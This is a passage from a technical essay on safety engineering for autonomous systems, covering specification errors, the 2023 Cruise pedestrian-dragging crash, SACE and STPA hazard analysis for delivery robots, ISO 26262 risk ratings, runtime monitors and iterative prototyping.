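FMLink concludes that about three-fifths of control-system failures are built in before operation begins, but the shares add up to 65%, which is closer to two-thirds.

These figures are not failure rates for industry in general, though they are often treated that way. HSE describes its booklet as a way to raise awareness through cases of obvious, preventable defects, so the sample was chosen for teaching. Even if the 34 incidents were a random sample, the true share for specification could be anywhere from about 30% to 60%. Analysts can also disagree about the primary cause. If a controller responds badly to a situation missing from its specification, one analyst may blame the specification and another the design. The review does show that specification errors were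 a common cause of incidents in ordinary control systems, most of which had far simpler tasks than driving through a city.

### Why autonomy makes specification errors likelier

A porter taking a parcel across town knows not to block the pavement without being told. For a delivery robot, somebody has to write this down or find a way for the robot to learn it. *Spec bugs* (Hollander, 2025) describes a delivery robot that stood still and kept a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the pavement. Probably nobody had thought that a stationary robot could be unsafe. The robot would have passed any test that checked only for collisions.

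Hollander is chief technology officer of Foretellix, a company that sells testing tools for autonomous systems. He suggests that specification errors may be the biggest killer in AI-based autonomy, but he supports this with examples rather than counts, and his company benefits if customers agree.

Driving is hard to specify even though it has written rules, because those rules were written for people. The UK Highway Code tells drivers who have just overtaken to return to the left promptly, but without cutting in. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) points out that learner drivers spend much of their time on the special cases of such rules, and that the driving test checks whether they interpret them as other drivers do. An engineer might make the rule precise by requiring a gap of 10 metres before moving back. A car covers that distance in about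 1.1 seconds at 20 mph, but in a third of a second at 70 mph, which most drivers would call cutting in.

Other road users also make E harder to write. The Highway Code tells drivers not to pull out if that would make another driver slow down. To follow this rule, a driverless car needs assumptions about what the other driver will do, and Abeywickrama and colleagues warn that the safety of the whole system is in question if those assumptions fail. They think autonomy worsens specification problems that other systems also have, because autonomous systems run for a long time among people whose behaviour designers can hardly anticipate.

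According to Hollander, teams that train a single model to do most of the driving often start with almost no specification beyond imitating good human drivers and driving more safely than they do. The teams then add scenarios and checks, which gradually become the specification. They don't have to define everything in advance, but at any given time the specification covers only what someone has already thought to check.

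The training data can also contain errors. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025), a survey of research on requirements for learned components, describes "pedestrian" as a concept that nobody can fully specify. Even the same person may label the same example differently at different times. In one experiment covered by the survey, people labelled a set of web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average only 81% of their second labels matched their first. People may label pedestrians more consistently than web pages. But a child on a scooter or someone half inside a parked car could easily get different labels on different days, and no test against those labels would reveal which was right for safety.

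High scores can hide the same problem. Abeywickrama and colleagues mention AI systems for detecting COVID-19 in X-ray images, which can be highly accurate by using irrelevant image features instead of signs of the disease. Such a system meets its accuracy target without meeting the requirement that the target was supposed to represent.

Shahbeigi and Hawkins think partial specification is the most workable answer. Engineers specify what they can, such as the possible arrangements of a human body's limbs, let the system learn the rest, and monitor it in use to catch what the specification missed. How complete a partial specification needs to be remains an open question. They also acknowledge that neither SACE, of which Hawkins is the first author, nor AMLAS gives detailed guidance on how to write safety requirements for a learned component or how to judge whether they are good enough.

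Many robots lack even the requirements that would be easy to write. *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* (Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues, 2021) draws on ten years of testing more than 25 autonomous systems at Carnegie Mellon University. Most of the systems' design documents contained no testable safety specification. The testers recorded the messages that a system's parts exchanged during normal operation, changed some of the values and replayed the messages. They looked for software crashes and for broken invariants, which are conditions that must always hold, such as a speed limit.

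Among the mature systems, only one, an unmanned ground vehicle, came with a concrete safety specification. The testers found 27 bugs in it, 22 of which they would have missed if they had looked only for crashes. For the other systems, they had to work out invariants from manuals or normal behaviour, and they admit that they may have missed properties the developers intended but never communicated. (The paper's text and table give different bug counts for two of the smaller systems, so the ground vehicle is the firmest evidence.)

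Some of the broken invariants were simple. In ArduPilot, an open-source drone platform, the speed in each direction stayed within the limit while the drone's actual speed exceeded it. If the limit is 5 metres per second, a drone that moves north at 4 and east at 4 passes both checks while travelling at about 5.7. The testers also reported that a robot built to assist people could hit its own body with its arm. The developers did not fix the bug, and the arm later hit the robot's body in use, wrecking the tool at the end of the arm. Writing a requirement helps only if someone acts on the result. Still, the testers found safety violations in every system they analysed, often with rules that take a few lines to write.

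### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, set off from a traffic light in San Francisco next to a Nissan with a human driver. A pedestrian who was crossing against the signal had passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

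Exponent, a consultancy that Cruise hired, wrote the engineering analysis. Cruise (2024) filed it with the California Public Utilities Commission, together with a law firm's report on the company's dealings with regulators. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) uses both reports to draw safety lessons that neither was meant to cover, and advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible. The times below are Exponent's, measured from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

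| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again and drags her |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

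Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. Before and after the crash, the car's behaviour came from both what its designers had specified and what its software could perceive.

While the pedestrian was crossing the Cruise car's lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, so it would count as a success under any measure of prediction accuracy. Koopman considers the acceleration inconsistent with California's traffic rules, which require drivers to take due care and to slow down or do whatever else is necessary to protect someone in a crosswalk. Accelerating also left less time to react to anything unexpected.

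The Cruise car's software was not required to consider whether other road users might hit each other. It had predicted paths for a Nissan and a pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would get in the Cruise car's way. The car therefore kept going at much the same speed after the Nissan struck the pedestrian. Cruise staff later called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a crash "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical".

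It is less clear how much a better specification would have helped at this point. Exponent estimates that a human driver would have needed 2 to 3 seconds to react to the Nissan's impact and just over one second to brake, which is more time than was available. A computer can react faster, and on the same figures it could have taken up to 1.7 seconds to react and still stopped in time. But Exponent writes that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had responded to the first impact. The published version redacts much of the supporting analysis.

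The evidence about the dragging is better. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator, describes the rule that applied. After a collision, the car would in many cases pull over out of traffic and in others stay where it was, depending on what it had hit, which part of the car was involved and how severe the impact seemed. For a frontal collision like this one, the software should have chosen an emergency stop.

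Instead, it recorded a side impact. Just before the collision, the laser sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the tracking data placed her beside the car rather than in front of it. This error led the software to choose the pull-over. The car could have stayed in the outermost lane, where it already was, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected that position.

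By then the software had also stopped reliably recognising her as a pedestrian, but this didn't affect its choice of response, because Cruise's designers had it treat everything other than a motor vehicle or large object as a vulnerable person. They had allowed for uncertainty about what the car had hit, but not about where the person was.

Exponent names the software's error in locating the impact as the root cause, and with the right location the car would have stayed still. But the rule was flawed even if the software always located impacts correctly. Someone struck by the side of a car can fall under its wheels, and the rule allowed the car to move before anyone had checked. Koopman argues that the car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be under the car, is unambiguous. He would have it wait briefly for confirmation from remote staff,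 who in this case connected within five seconds of the impact, after the pull-over had begun. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), a follow-up paper, concludes that waiting for this confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely.

Fixing either the poor tracking or the pull-over rule would have been enough that night. Under ISO 21448, the first was a performance insufficiency and the second was an insufficiency of specification. Changing the rule does more for safety because it also protects people when the sensors or the map are wrong for some other reason, but it means more cars will stand in traffic while they wait. Koopman suspects that criticism of stranded robotaxis pushed Cruise towards moving its cars quickly, though he presents this as plausible rather than established.

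The industry's terminology may have made the rule look safer than it was. The pull-over was meant to achieve a "minimal risk condition", which the relevant industry document defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman notes that the risk in that state need not be minimal. A car parked at the kerb with a person underneath would meet the definition and pass a test based on it.

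Cruise recalled all 950 copies of the software. It says the updated car would have stayed still in the same situation. It describes the remedy only as an update to the collision detection subsystem, which both detects the impact and chooses the response, so readers can't tell whether Cruise changed the rule or just improved the detection.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a slightly earlier version of the filing, estimated that the subsystem could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. A test fleet driving 10,000 miles a day would need almost three years to cover even 10 million. Cruise spent about three weeks searching its past driving data and simulating similar situations to find out how often the problem might recur.

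## Hazard and risk analysis when no person is in control

Cruise's pull-over rule did harm because it made no allowance for a person under the car. Engineers should find such situations during hazard analysis, which changes more than any other lifecycle activity when nobody is in control. *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, 2022) points out that people make the important decisions in a conventional system, and that training, procedures and supervision help them decide safely. When the machine decides, engineers have to work out in advance which of its decisions could hurt someone.

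All three researchers also worked on SACE, and they tried their method on small robots that deliver packages in a University of York building. These robots are simple enough to follow through the whole analysis, which covers five of the eight SACE stages. Each stage also adds an argument to the safety case.

| SACE stage | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | The concept: what people want the robot for | The tasks it does unaided, its operational domain and its operating scenarios, with checks on the last two |
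| 2. Hazardous scenarios | The domain and the scenarios | An analysis of the robot's decisions, a list of hazardous scenarios and a check on the list |
| 3. Safe operating concept | All of the above, and a definition of "sufficiently safe" | Rules for the robot's behaviour, with reasons why they are enough |
| 4. Safety requirements | Requirements from the level above, and the design at this level | Requirements for this level, with reasons why they keep the original intent |
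| 7. Operation outside the context | The domain, what lies outside it, the ways of crossing its boundary, and the risks people accept | A way of recognising the boundary, a strategy for the far side and evidence that both work |

### Where the robot works and what it does

The York building has three floors of offices, laboratories and meeting rooms, a goods lift, and a large atrium with a reception area. A building management system opens doors and operates the lift for the robots. A central server assigns jobs, but each robot controls its own movement. Osborne and colleagues divided a delivery into requesting a robot, loading, travelling and unloading. For the travelling stage, they listed six special cases: a moving object in the path, a static object, a forbidden zone, the lift, a doorway and a blind corner. The four actors in their use cases are the sender, the receiver, the building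 system and the server. The analysis treats a passer-by as a moving object in the path, not as an actor.

Next, the developer describes the operational domain and decides how much detail to include. Too little detail hides problems such as the glass door, but Hawkins and colleagues warn that too much makes the analysis unmanageable. Ten features with three possible values each give 59,049 combinations, and each additional three-valued feature triples the number.

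The operating scenarios add sequences of events to the domain, and anything missing from the domain will probably be missing from the scenarios too. Things unrelated to the robot's task, such as a cleaner's bucket, are easy to forget. Hawkins and colleagues recommend having people with varied experience review the scenarios, simulating them so that reviewers picture the same thing, and comparing them with records from robots already in use. The developer of a new kind of robot won't have such records.

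### Analysing the robot's decisions

A hazardous scenario in SACE combines what the robot is doing, the state of its surroundings and what the robot decides. In one example from York, a robot on its way to a destination approaches a blind corner with a static object in its path and decides to continue at the same speed. A mistaken understanding of its surroundings is only one possible cause of that decision, so it is not part of the scenario.

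Osborne and colleagues find these scenarios through decision safety analysis, which has five steps. First, analysts identify the relevant features of the surroundings, here the corner and the object. Second, they mark each point where the robot must make a decision and list its options. The robot controls only its speed and direction, so it can carry on, slow down, take another route, or stop and wait. Third, they combine each option with the real situation and with what the robot has registered. A blind corner may or may not exist, and the robot may or may not have registered one, so the four options give 16 combinations. Fourth, they work out what happens in each. The table covers the 12 combinations where a corner exists or the robot has registered one.

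| Option | Corner exists, robot has registered it | Corner exists, robot has missed it | No corner, robot has registered one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on at the same speed | Collision | Hazardous | Safe, but only because of a planning bug |
| Carry on more slowly | Collision, perhaps less severe | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | Safe, but only because of a planning bug |
| Take another route | Correct | Safe, but based on a misunderstanding | Safe, but only because of a planning bug |
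| Stop and wait | Safe but inefficient | Safe but inefficient | Sudden stop may be unsafe |

In the last step, the analysts look for ways to prevent the hazardous outcomes by tracing each one back to the points where the robot could have misunderstood something. They carry out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) only at those points, using guide words such as "more", "less" or "part of" to prompt ideas about what could deviate from the design. For the blind corner, Osborne and colleagues arrived at six requirements. For instance, the robot must slow to 0.25 metres per second and give visible and audible alerts, and the building system must enforce lower speeds near blind corners. The building system has no information about a bag that someone has left against a desk, so the robot must also detect when it cannot see as far as usual. Another requirement, that the robot "shall not falsely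 detect" blind corners, allows no errors, so engineers would have to turn it into an error rate before they could test it.

The whole analysis produced 32 safety requirements, three for the building system and 29 for the robots. As a check, the team also carried out a full HAZOP on every logical step of the journey and the other tasks. It ran to 834 lines and added no requirements for the robots. This is good evidence that the shorter method saves work, but weaker evidence that it finds everything, because both analyses used the same description of the tasks and could share its gaps. Osborne and colleagues do not claim that the result applies to other systems, since they tested one kind of robot in a building that its owners control.

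The saving also depends on judging the outcomes correctly, because analysts drop those they judge safe from further study. Osborne and colleagues mark stopping at a real blind corner as safe but inefficient. In a similar SACE table about an object in the robot's path, Hawkins and colleagues mark stopping as a possible obstruction hazard. The case of the wheelchair user who could not get onto the pavement supports the SACE classification. True-or-false entries also leave out some errors. The Cruise car had detected a pedestrian but got her location wrong, and a table with only "present" and "absent" does not cover that error.

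### What STPA adds

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as failures of control. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) describes its four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram showing which people or components give orders to which parts of the system, and what information comes back. For each order, they ask whether it could be hazardous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or continue it for too long or stop it too soon. Finally, they look for scenarios that would explain each unsafe order.

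Suppose the order is to slow down. If the robot's software does not give the order before a blind corner, the robot may hit someone. If it gives the order abruptly in a busy corridor, a person walking behind may trip over the robot. If it cancels the order too soon, the robot speeds up before it has cleared the corner.

To explain the first case, analysts examine each controller's model of what it controls. The building system might send speed limits only for permanent corners, while the robot's software treats the absence of a limit as meaning that the view is clear. When someone parks a trolley beside a doorway, the building system sends no limit and the robot passes at full speed. Nothing has broken and both programs meet their specifications, so a failure mode and effects analysis could easily miss the problem.

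*Generating Formal Model-Based Safety Requirements for Complex, Software- and Human-Intensive Systems* (Thomas and Leveson, 2012) lists flawed requirements, harmful interactions between components and software errors as causes that older techniques overlook. One such technique is fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back through combinations of failures. Leveson developed STPA, so she has an interest in the comparison. Diemert and Weber applied STPA to three systems from the research literature, which shows that it can be used on them but not how many hazards another method would have missed. Analysts can also find the problem with the trolley using a HAZOP if they apply the guide words to the messages between the building and the robot.

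The methods work well together. NHTSA (2018), the US road safety regulator, used HAZOP, failure mode and effects analysis and STPA on a lane-keeping system, and identified five safety goals for the vehicle. For the delivery robot, decision safety analysis closely examines each choice, while STPA covers the building system, the server and the staff. Analysts using STPA can still miss a command that nobody put in the diagram.

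### Rating the risk without a driver

After identifying the hazards, engineers rate them. The effect of removing the person is easiest to see in cars. Engineers using ISO 26262 grade severity from S0 to S3 (fatal), exposure from E0 to E4 (very frequent) and controllability from C0 to C3. The three grades determine an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D, with D the strictest. If no grade is zero, engineers can find the level by adding the three numbers, a shortcut given in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018). A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total gives "quality management" (QM), for which ordinary good engineering is enough. For hazards that can kill (S3), the results are as follows.

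| Exposure | C1, easily controllable | C2 | C3, difficult or impossible to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

If almost any driver could correct a potentially fatal steering fault that arises in everyday driving, the sum is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 and the level is B. If nobody can correct it, the sum is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 and the level is D. The target for dangerous random hardware failures then drops from 100 to 10 per billion hours, and the standard's other demands increase too. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists brake-light outages under level B and some self-steering failures under level D.

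The change affects most hazards. Of the 12 combinations of severity and exposure, excluding the zero classes, three receive an ASIL when the driver can easily control the event, and nine do when nobody can. Schildbach expects controllability to rise to C3 for automated vehicles in general, because the people on board may be blind or may never have learned to drive. People outside the car can sometimes get out of its way, but according to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), their ability to control the situation is often limited. The controllability grade is also uncertain when a person and a machine share the driving, a problem that came up in a workshop Monkhouse (2022) ran for a doctoral thesis at York.

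If almost every hazard is C3, the grade no longer helps engineers tell hazards apart, and it doesn't measure how well the car can protect people by itself. Shinde and colleagues propose measuring "transferability", the car's ability to switch to a fallback and reach a safe state in time. They grade it from T0 (best) to T3 and compare the grade claimed for the design with the grade that tests support in particular conditions. For example, a developer might claim T0 for a truck with duplicate brakes and steering. On a road with a blocked hard shoulder, tests might support only T2, because the truck can only stop in its lane. A gap of two grades makes the claim invalid in those conditions unless the developer changes the design or the operational domain. Shinde and colleagues don't set the pass marks for each grade, so engineers can't simply swap their scale into the standard.

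Rare events can be rated too low. A fatal, uncontrollable hazard is rated only ASIL A if its exposure is in the lowest class. *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (2024) reports that some scenarios for emergency manoeuvres are rated A or QM because they are so rare, although rare events are the reason for having such manoeuvres. The paper concludes that the ordinary rating can't determine their safety goals. *Risk Management Core* (2023) criticises the ASIL more generally for combining the question of how far to reduce a risk with the question of how dependable the protection must be. It separates the two again, using requirements drawn from IEC 61508.

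### From safe behaviour to component requirements

In stage 3, the developer writes the safe operating concept, which also defines "sufficiently safe". Paraphrased, one SACE example is that while the robot is moving and a person is present, it must sound a warning. A fixed sentence pattern like this reduces ambiguity, but the engineers still have to define "present". The concept may also include reduced operating domains, which are tighter limits for particular conditions. For example, if the depth camera fails, the robot might have to move slowly and keep to straight corridors until someone repairs the camera.

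Rules that each deal with their own hazard can still work against each other. If the robot sounds an alert at every corner all day, office workers may learn to ignore it. There may also be no agreed standard to judge the rules by. Hawkins and colleagues describe a public consultation by the UK Law Commission on how safe a driverless car should be. The consultation offered three comparisons with human drivers, including a competent and careful driver and the average driver, and none won majority support.

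Stage 4 turns the rules into requirements for parts of the robot. The York requirement to slow to 0.25 metres per second when "approaching" a blind corner does not say how far away that is. Suppose the robot travels at 1 metre per second, takes half a second to recognise the corner and start braking, and slows by 0.5 metres per second every second. The distance it needs is

1 × 0.5 + (1² − 0.25²) / (2 × 0.5) ≈ 1.44 metres.

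The camera and its software must therefore recognise the corner from at least 1.44 metres away. If a wet floor halves the robot's deceleration, the distance rises to about 2.4 metres. An engineer who leaves wet floors out of the operational domain will specify 1.44 metres, and the robot will meet that requirement in testing. Osborne and colleagues accept that such limits are hard to set and leave them to later work.

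The requirements also change with the design. If the company buys a camera that recognises corners only from 1.2 metres, the team could lower the robot's top speed to 0.9 metres per second or add another sensor. Either choice leads to new requirements for other parts, so the team may have to repeat this stage several times. Tracing a lower-level requirement to a higher-level one shows only that the two are connected, and under SACE the developer must also explain why the lower-level one is enough to satisfy the higher-level one.

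### Outside the operational domain

A robot may eventually encounter conditions outside the domain it was built for, such as a corridor flooded by a burst pipe or an atrium filled with people during an evacuation. In stage 7, the developer analyses the hazards outside the domain, perhaps with HAZOP or STPA, and plans how the robot will detect that it has left the domain.

Sensors often can't measure the boundary directly. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that may drive only in rain below a certain intensity. The car treats its automatic wipers switching to high speed as the boundary, which is acceptable because they switch before the rain reaches the limit. Wheel slip would reveal a wet floor too late for the delivery robot, because its wheels would slip only after it had driven onto the water. Near a boundary, a system may also switch rapidly between "inside" and "outside",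 so the developer might have it treat itself as outside for a minimum time.

The robot can be inside or outside its domain, and driving itself or not, which makes four states and 12 possible changes between them. The developer checks each change for danger, and the riskiest include continuing to drive autonomously after leaving the domain. Handing control to a person can also be dangerous, though it often seems the natural solution. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to steady the steering, and a car at 60 mph covers more than 900 metres in that time. People who seldom take over also get out of practice, and they are most likely to be needed when conditions are difficult.

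If nobody is available, the robot needs its own strategy for minimising risk. Returning to the domain is often the simplest, but the robot can't do that by moving if the problem is a power cut. Stopping at once might leave it across a fire door during an evacuation. Pulling in beside a wall, away from doors, would be better if its sensors still work in the dark. Hawkins and colleagues admit that engineers can analyse only the conditions outside the domain that they can imagine.

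### Can the list of scenarios ever be complete?

All of this work depends on the list of scenarios, because a scenario that nobody thinks of gets no hazard analysis, requirement or test. Failing to find new scenarios doesn't prove that the list is complete. Hawkins and colleagues accept that a place like a city street has too many scenarios to list in full.

The confidence argument is the developer's case that the list of hazardous scenarios is good enough. For a robot in an office building, the reasons might be that analysts considered every feature of the building and every decision, that independent reviewers checked their work, and that simulations revealed no new hazards. These reasons are fairly persuasive for an office building but much less so for a city. The SACE template also has the developer claim to have identified all hazardous scenarios, which reviews and simulations can't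 establish. A claim that new hazards now turn up rarely would be easier to defend.

Developers can also add monitors that detect unexpected situations while the system runs. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) explains why this is hard with learned components. Many monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned, so they need assurance too. A monitor that checks whether the system is inside its operational domain needs a complete description of that domain, so the original objection applies to it as well. Some dangerous inputs look ordinary, and nobody can specify a detector for a problem they don't know about. Even so, monitoring can catch the more obvious surprises, and engineers can then add them to the list of hazards.

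Restricting where and when a system operates shortens the list of situations to analyse. Schildbach thinks that keeping automated vehicles to well-defined environments would make them somewhat easier to specify. The York robots could stay out of the atrium during public events or run only at night, but they would be less useful, and a bag beside a desk could still create a blind corner that nobody had listed.

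The best reply is to limit what the untrusted part of the system can do, so that engineers need not foresee every cause of trouble. Suppose learned software chooses the robot's path and speed, while a simple, separate circuit with its own scanner cuts the power whenever something is too close. The circuit will react to a bag, a child or an object that nobody thought of. In the general pattern, which Fenn and colleagues call runtime assurance, a trusted monitor checks the complex function and switches to a trusted alternative when safety is at risk. They find the evidence that it works in aviation compelling.

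Aircraft engineers grade functions from A (strictest) to E by how rigorously they must be developed. In a critical system of this kind, the monitor, the switch and the alternative would have to meet level A, while the complex function could meet level C. Current aviation practice allows this only if the complex function reaches level C, the monitor correctly detects all of that function's failures in all operating conditions, and no such failure can disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues think engineers could meet the last condition by isolating the monitor, but they find it unclear whether learned components can meet the other two.

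The monitor's design also matters. If its scanner can't detect glass, it will let the robot drive into a glass door. If it uses images that the learned software has already processed, one fault could cause errors in both. A very cautious monitor would leave the robot standing still for much of the day. Cutting the power is a reasonable fallback for a robot in a corridor, but an aircraft in flight needs one that keeps it flying.

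Fenn and colleagues also assess two narrower ways of limiting learned components, both proposed for cars. In the first, software replaces an uncertain estimate with a worst-case value. The delivery robot, for example, would assume a wet floor whenever it was unsure and look for corners from 2.4 metres. This method depends on a reliable measure of uncertainty, but a learned component can be highly confident and wrong. The second method enlarges the box that an image-recognition network draws around each object, to guarantee that the box contains the whole object. The guarantee covers only objects the network detects, so the method does not help if the network misses a person.

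Even a perfect collision circuit would cover only the hazards its scanner can measure. It would not stop the robot from blocking a fire exit, and it could leave the robot there by cutting the power. Engineers still have to find that hazard by thinking through scenarios.

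## The prototyping loop, step by step

Some hazards are hard to think of in a meeting but obvious when you watch the machine work. To find them early, engineers using an iterative lifecycle treat the specification as a hypothesis about what will be safe, build a small prototype that could prove it wrong, and revise the specification before they commit to a design. In terms of the formula S, E ⊢ R, they use the prototype to check the assumptions in E and find out whether R is what people need, while all three are still easy to change.

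ISO 21448 already contains such a loop. *The DevSafeOps Dilemma* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel et al., 2025) explains that engineers who follow the standard set acceptance criteria, such as at most one hazardous event in a given number of kilometres. If the system misses any of these, the engineers have to change the design and the specification. But they need a fairly complete system to measure against such criteria. With prototypes, they can find some of the same mistakes earlier, when they can correct them in an afternoon without a recall.

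### Boehm's spiral and the York papers

Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, set out the best-known version of the idea in the 1980s. In his spiral model, a project goes through the same four activities several times, at growing cost. The team sets objectives and lists ways of meeting them, tries to resolve the biggest risks, often with a prototype, builds and checks the next version, and then plans the next turn. Boehm treated a project as a test of the hypothesis that software would improve some operation, and expected the team to stop if the hypothesis failed.

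Risk also determines how long prototyping lasts. If the team knows what users need and the main remaining risk is in writing the program, it can then follow the ordinary sequence of steps. Boehm was mostly concerned with risks to the project, such as a program that nobody wants to use, which can raise different questions from risks to people. A robot company's biggest uncertainty may be whether customers will pay for deliveries. If it applies the spiral without adapting it, it could build several prototypes to test that before anyone checks how the robot handles kerbs.

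Researchers at the University of York were working on lifecycles for autonomous systems well before robotaxis carried paying passengers. Alexander lists papers on structuring safety cases (2008) and deriving safety requirements (2009), and one with Gorry and Kelly called "Safety Lifecycle Activities for Autonomous Systems Development" (2010). Before starting a prototyping loop, a team has to decide what is inside the system. Alexander, Herbert and Kelly (2009), in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, point out that engineers can't analyse a system until they have made this decision, and that people have long disagreed about whether the operator is inside. They connect this with a dispute over whether operating staff follow a script or improvise. A team with a prototype can at least watch what the staff do and redraw the boundary if its first guess was wrong.

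### One turn of the loop

The delivery robot that kept a wheelchair user off the pavement was reportedly waiting on a kerb ramp, the short slope between pavement and road, in Pittsburgh in 2019. Hollander uses the case as an example of a "spec bug", which he defines as "a failure of the stated requirements to capture what we actually want". His slides link to a report in the student newspaper *The Pitt News*. The loop below is an illustration with invented measurements, not an account of how Starship developed the robot.

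The team starts with a draft specification of a page or two. Under one rule, the robot stops and waits if it is unsure whether it can safely cross a road. The hazard log lists collisions with people, collisions with cars and falls from the kerb. Waiting helps prevent all of them, so the rule looks safe on paper. The team also writes down the assumptions behind each rule, because the prototype will test them. For the waiting rule, the assumption is that people can walk round a stationary robot.

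Next, the team chooses the riskiest open question. Hollander gives testers the aim of reducing as much risk as possible each week with the resources they have. One rough way to apply this is to score each question:

priority = (chance that the assumption is false × harm if it is) / days needed to find out

| Open question | Chance the assumption is false | Harm, from 1 to 10 | Days | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
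| Can everyone get past a waiting robot? | 0.4 | 6 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Can the robot stop before the kerb on wet paving? | 0.2 | 8 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Will drivers see it on a crossing at night? | 0.3 | 10 | 10 | 0.3 |

These numbers are guesses, and they are most useful when people disagree about them. If one engineer puts the first chance at 0.05 and a colleague who uses a wheelchair puts it at 0.9, the team should find out why before it builds anything. The formula is also flawed, because a team that always takes the top question could keep postponing the one most likely to involve a death. The night-time question has the largest expected harm (3, against 2.4 and 1.6) and comes last only because it takes ten days to answer. The team therefore needs a separate rule against freezing the design before it has answered the severe questions.

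The table ranks only the questions people have thought to ask. Hollander writes that specification errors are obvious once someone has found them, but that nobody can list them all in advance. In this illustration, the first question is in the table because the team wrote "people can walk round a stationary robot" and someone objected to the word "walk".

The simplest prototype that can test the assumption is a tape measure. Suppose the ramp is 1.2 metres wide, the robot is 0.6 metres wide and a wheelchair needs 0.8 metres. Even if the robot waits at the edge of the ramp, it leaves a gap of only 0.6 metres. The team learns that the assumption is false before building anything.

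A prototype is still worth building, because the measurement doesn't show what the robot and the person will do when they meet. The team takes an old chassis, writes a short program that applies only the waiting rule, and fits a switch that cuts the power. A volunteer who uses a wheelchair then tries to get past the robot on a mock-up of the ramp in a closed car park.

After each run, the team sorts the surprises by cause. If the prototype did not do what the specification required, the fault is in the code. If it did, the team checks whether any of the listed assumptions was false. If the assumptions also held but the robot still endangered or blocked someone, the specification is wrong. Other surprises come from the prototype itself.

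| Surprise | Kind | What the team does next |
|---|---|---|
| The robot rolled 20 cm past its waiting line | Coding error | Fixes the program and repeats the run |
| The volunteer could not get past the waiting robot | False assumption | Checks every rule that relies on people getting round the robot |
| The light changed, and the robot set off and stopped just short of the volunteer's feet | Specification error | Rewrites the rule, which mentions the light but not the ramp, and repeats the hazard analysis |
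| The chassis tipped over on the lip of the ramp | Fault of the prototype | Adds the planned robot's stability to the open questions |

These kinds of error overlap, as they did with the water alarm, but sorting them is still useful because it determines how far back the team has to go. A coding error needs a new test, while the false assumption may also have affected the rules for doorways, bus stops and narrow pavements.

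The team then revises the hazard log and the specification. It adds "robot stationary on a kerb ramp" to the log, with the waiting rule as its cause. In the new draft of the specification, the robot waits at least a metre back from the ramp and sets off only if the far ramp is clear and the light will last long enough for it to cross. Crossing a 12-metre road at 1.2 metres per second takes 10 seconds.

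During those 10 seconds, somebody may start down the far ramp. The robot would then have to stop in the road or block the ramp, so the new rule has replaced one hazard with another that may be worse. This becomes the riskiest question for the next turn of the loop. The team may find that a robot able to climb an ordinary kerb could leave the ramps free for the people who need them. Such a robot would need different wheels, motors and battery, and changing these is practical only before the design is fixed.

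A trial without surprises should also change what the team believes, though by less than people might expect. Suppose the engineers think there is a 40% chance that an assumption is false. If it is false, a trial will reveal the problem 80% of the time, and if it is true, a trial will raise a false alarm 5% of the time. After one clean trial, the chance that the assumption is false is

(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.95) ≈ 12%.

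Two more clean trials would reduce it to about 0.6%, but only if the trials were independent. Three runs with the same volunteer on the same ramp provide little more evidence than one. In *An investigation into hazard-centric analysis of complex autonomous systems*, Downes (2013) proposes a more systematic version of this calculation. Analysts would run a simulation many times with random variations, use the results to update a model of which causes lead to which effects, and give the updated model to the people doing the HAZOP.

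### When to stop

At the end of each iteration, the team decides whether to repeat the loop or freeze a baseline. It should agree on the rules for this decision before the first iteration, because after many iterations people are likely to look for a reason to stop.

A sensible minimum for freezing is that every severe question in the hazard log has an answer and that the last two turns changed only code, not safety requirements. Two turns without a requirement change prove little if the team worked on easy questions, so they should count only if they addressed the highest-ranked questions open at the time.

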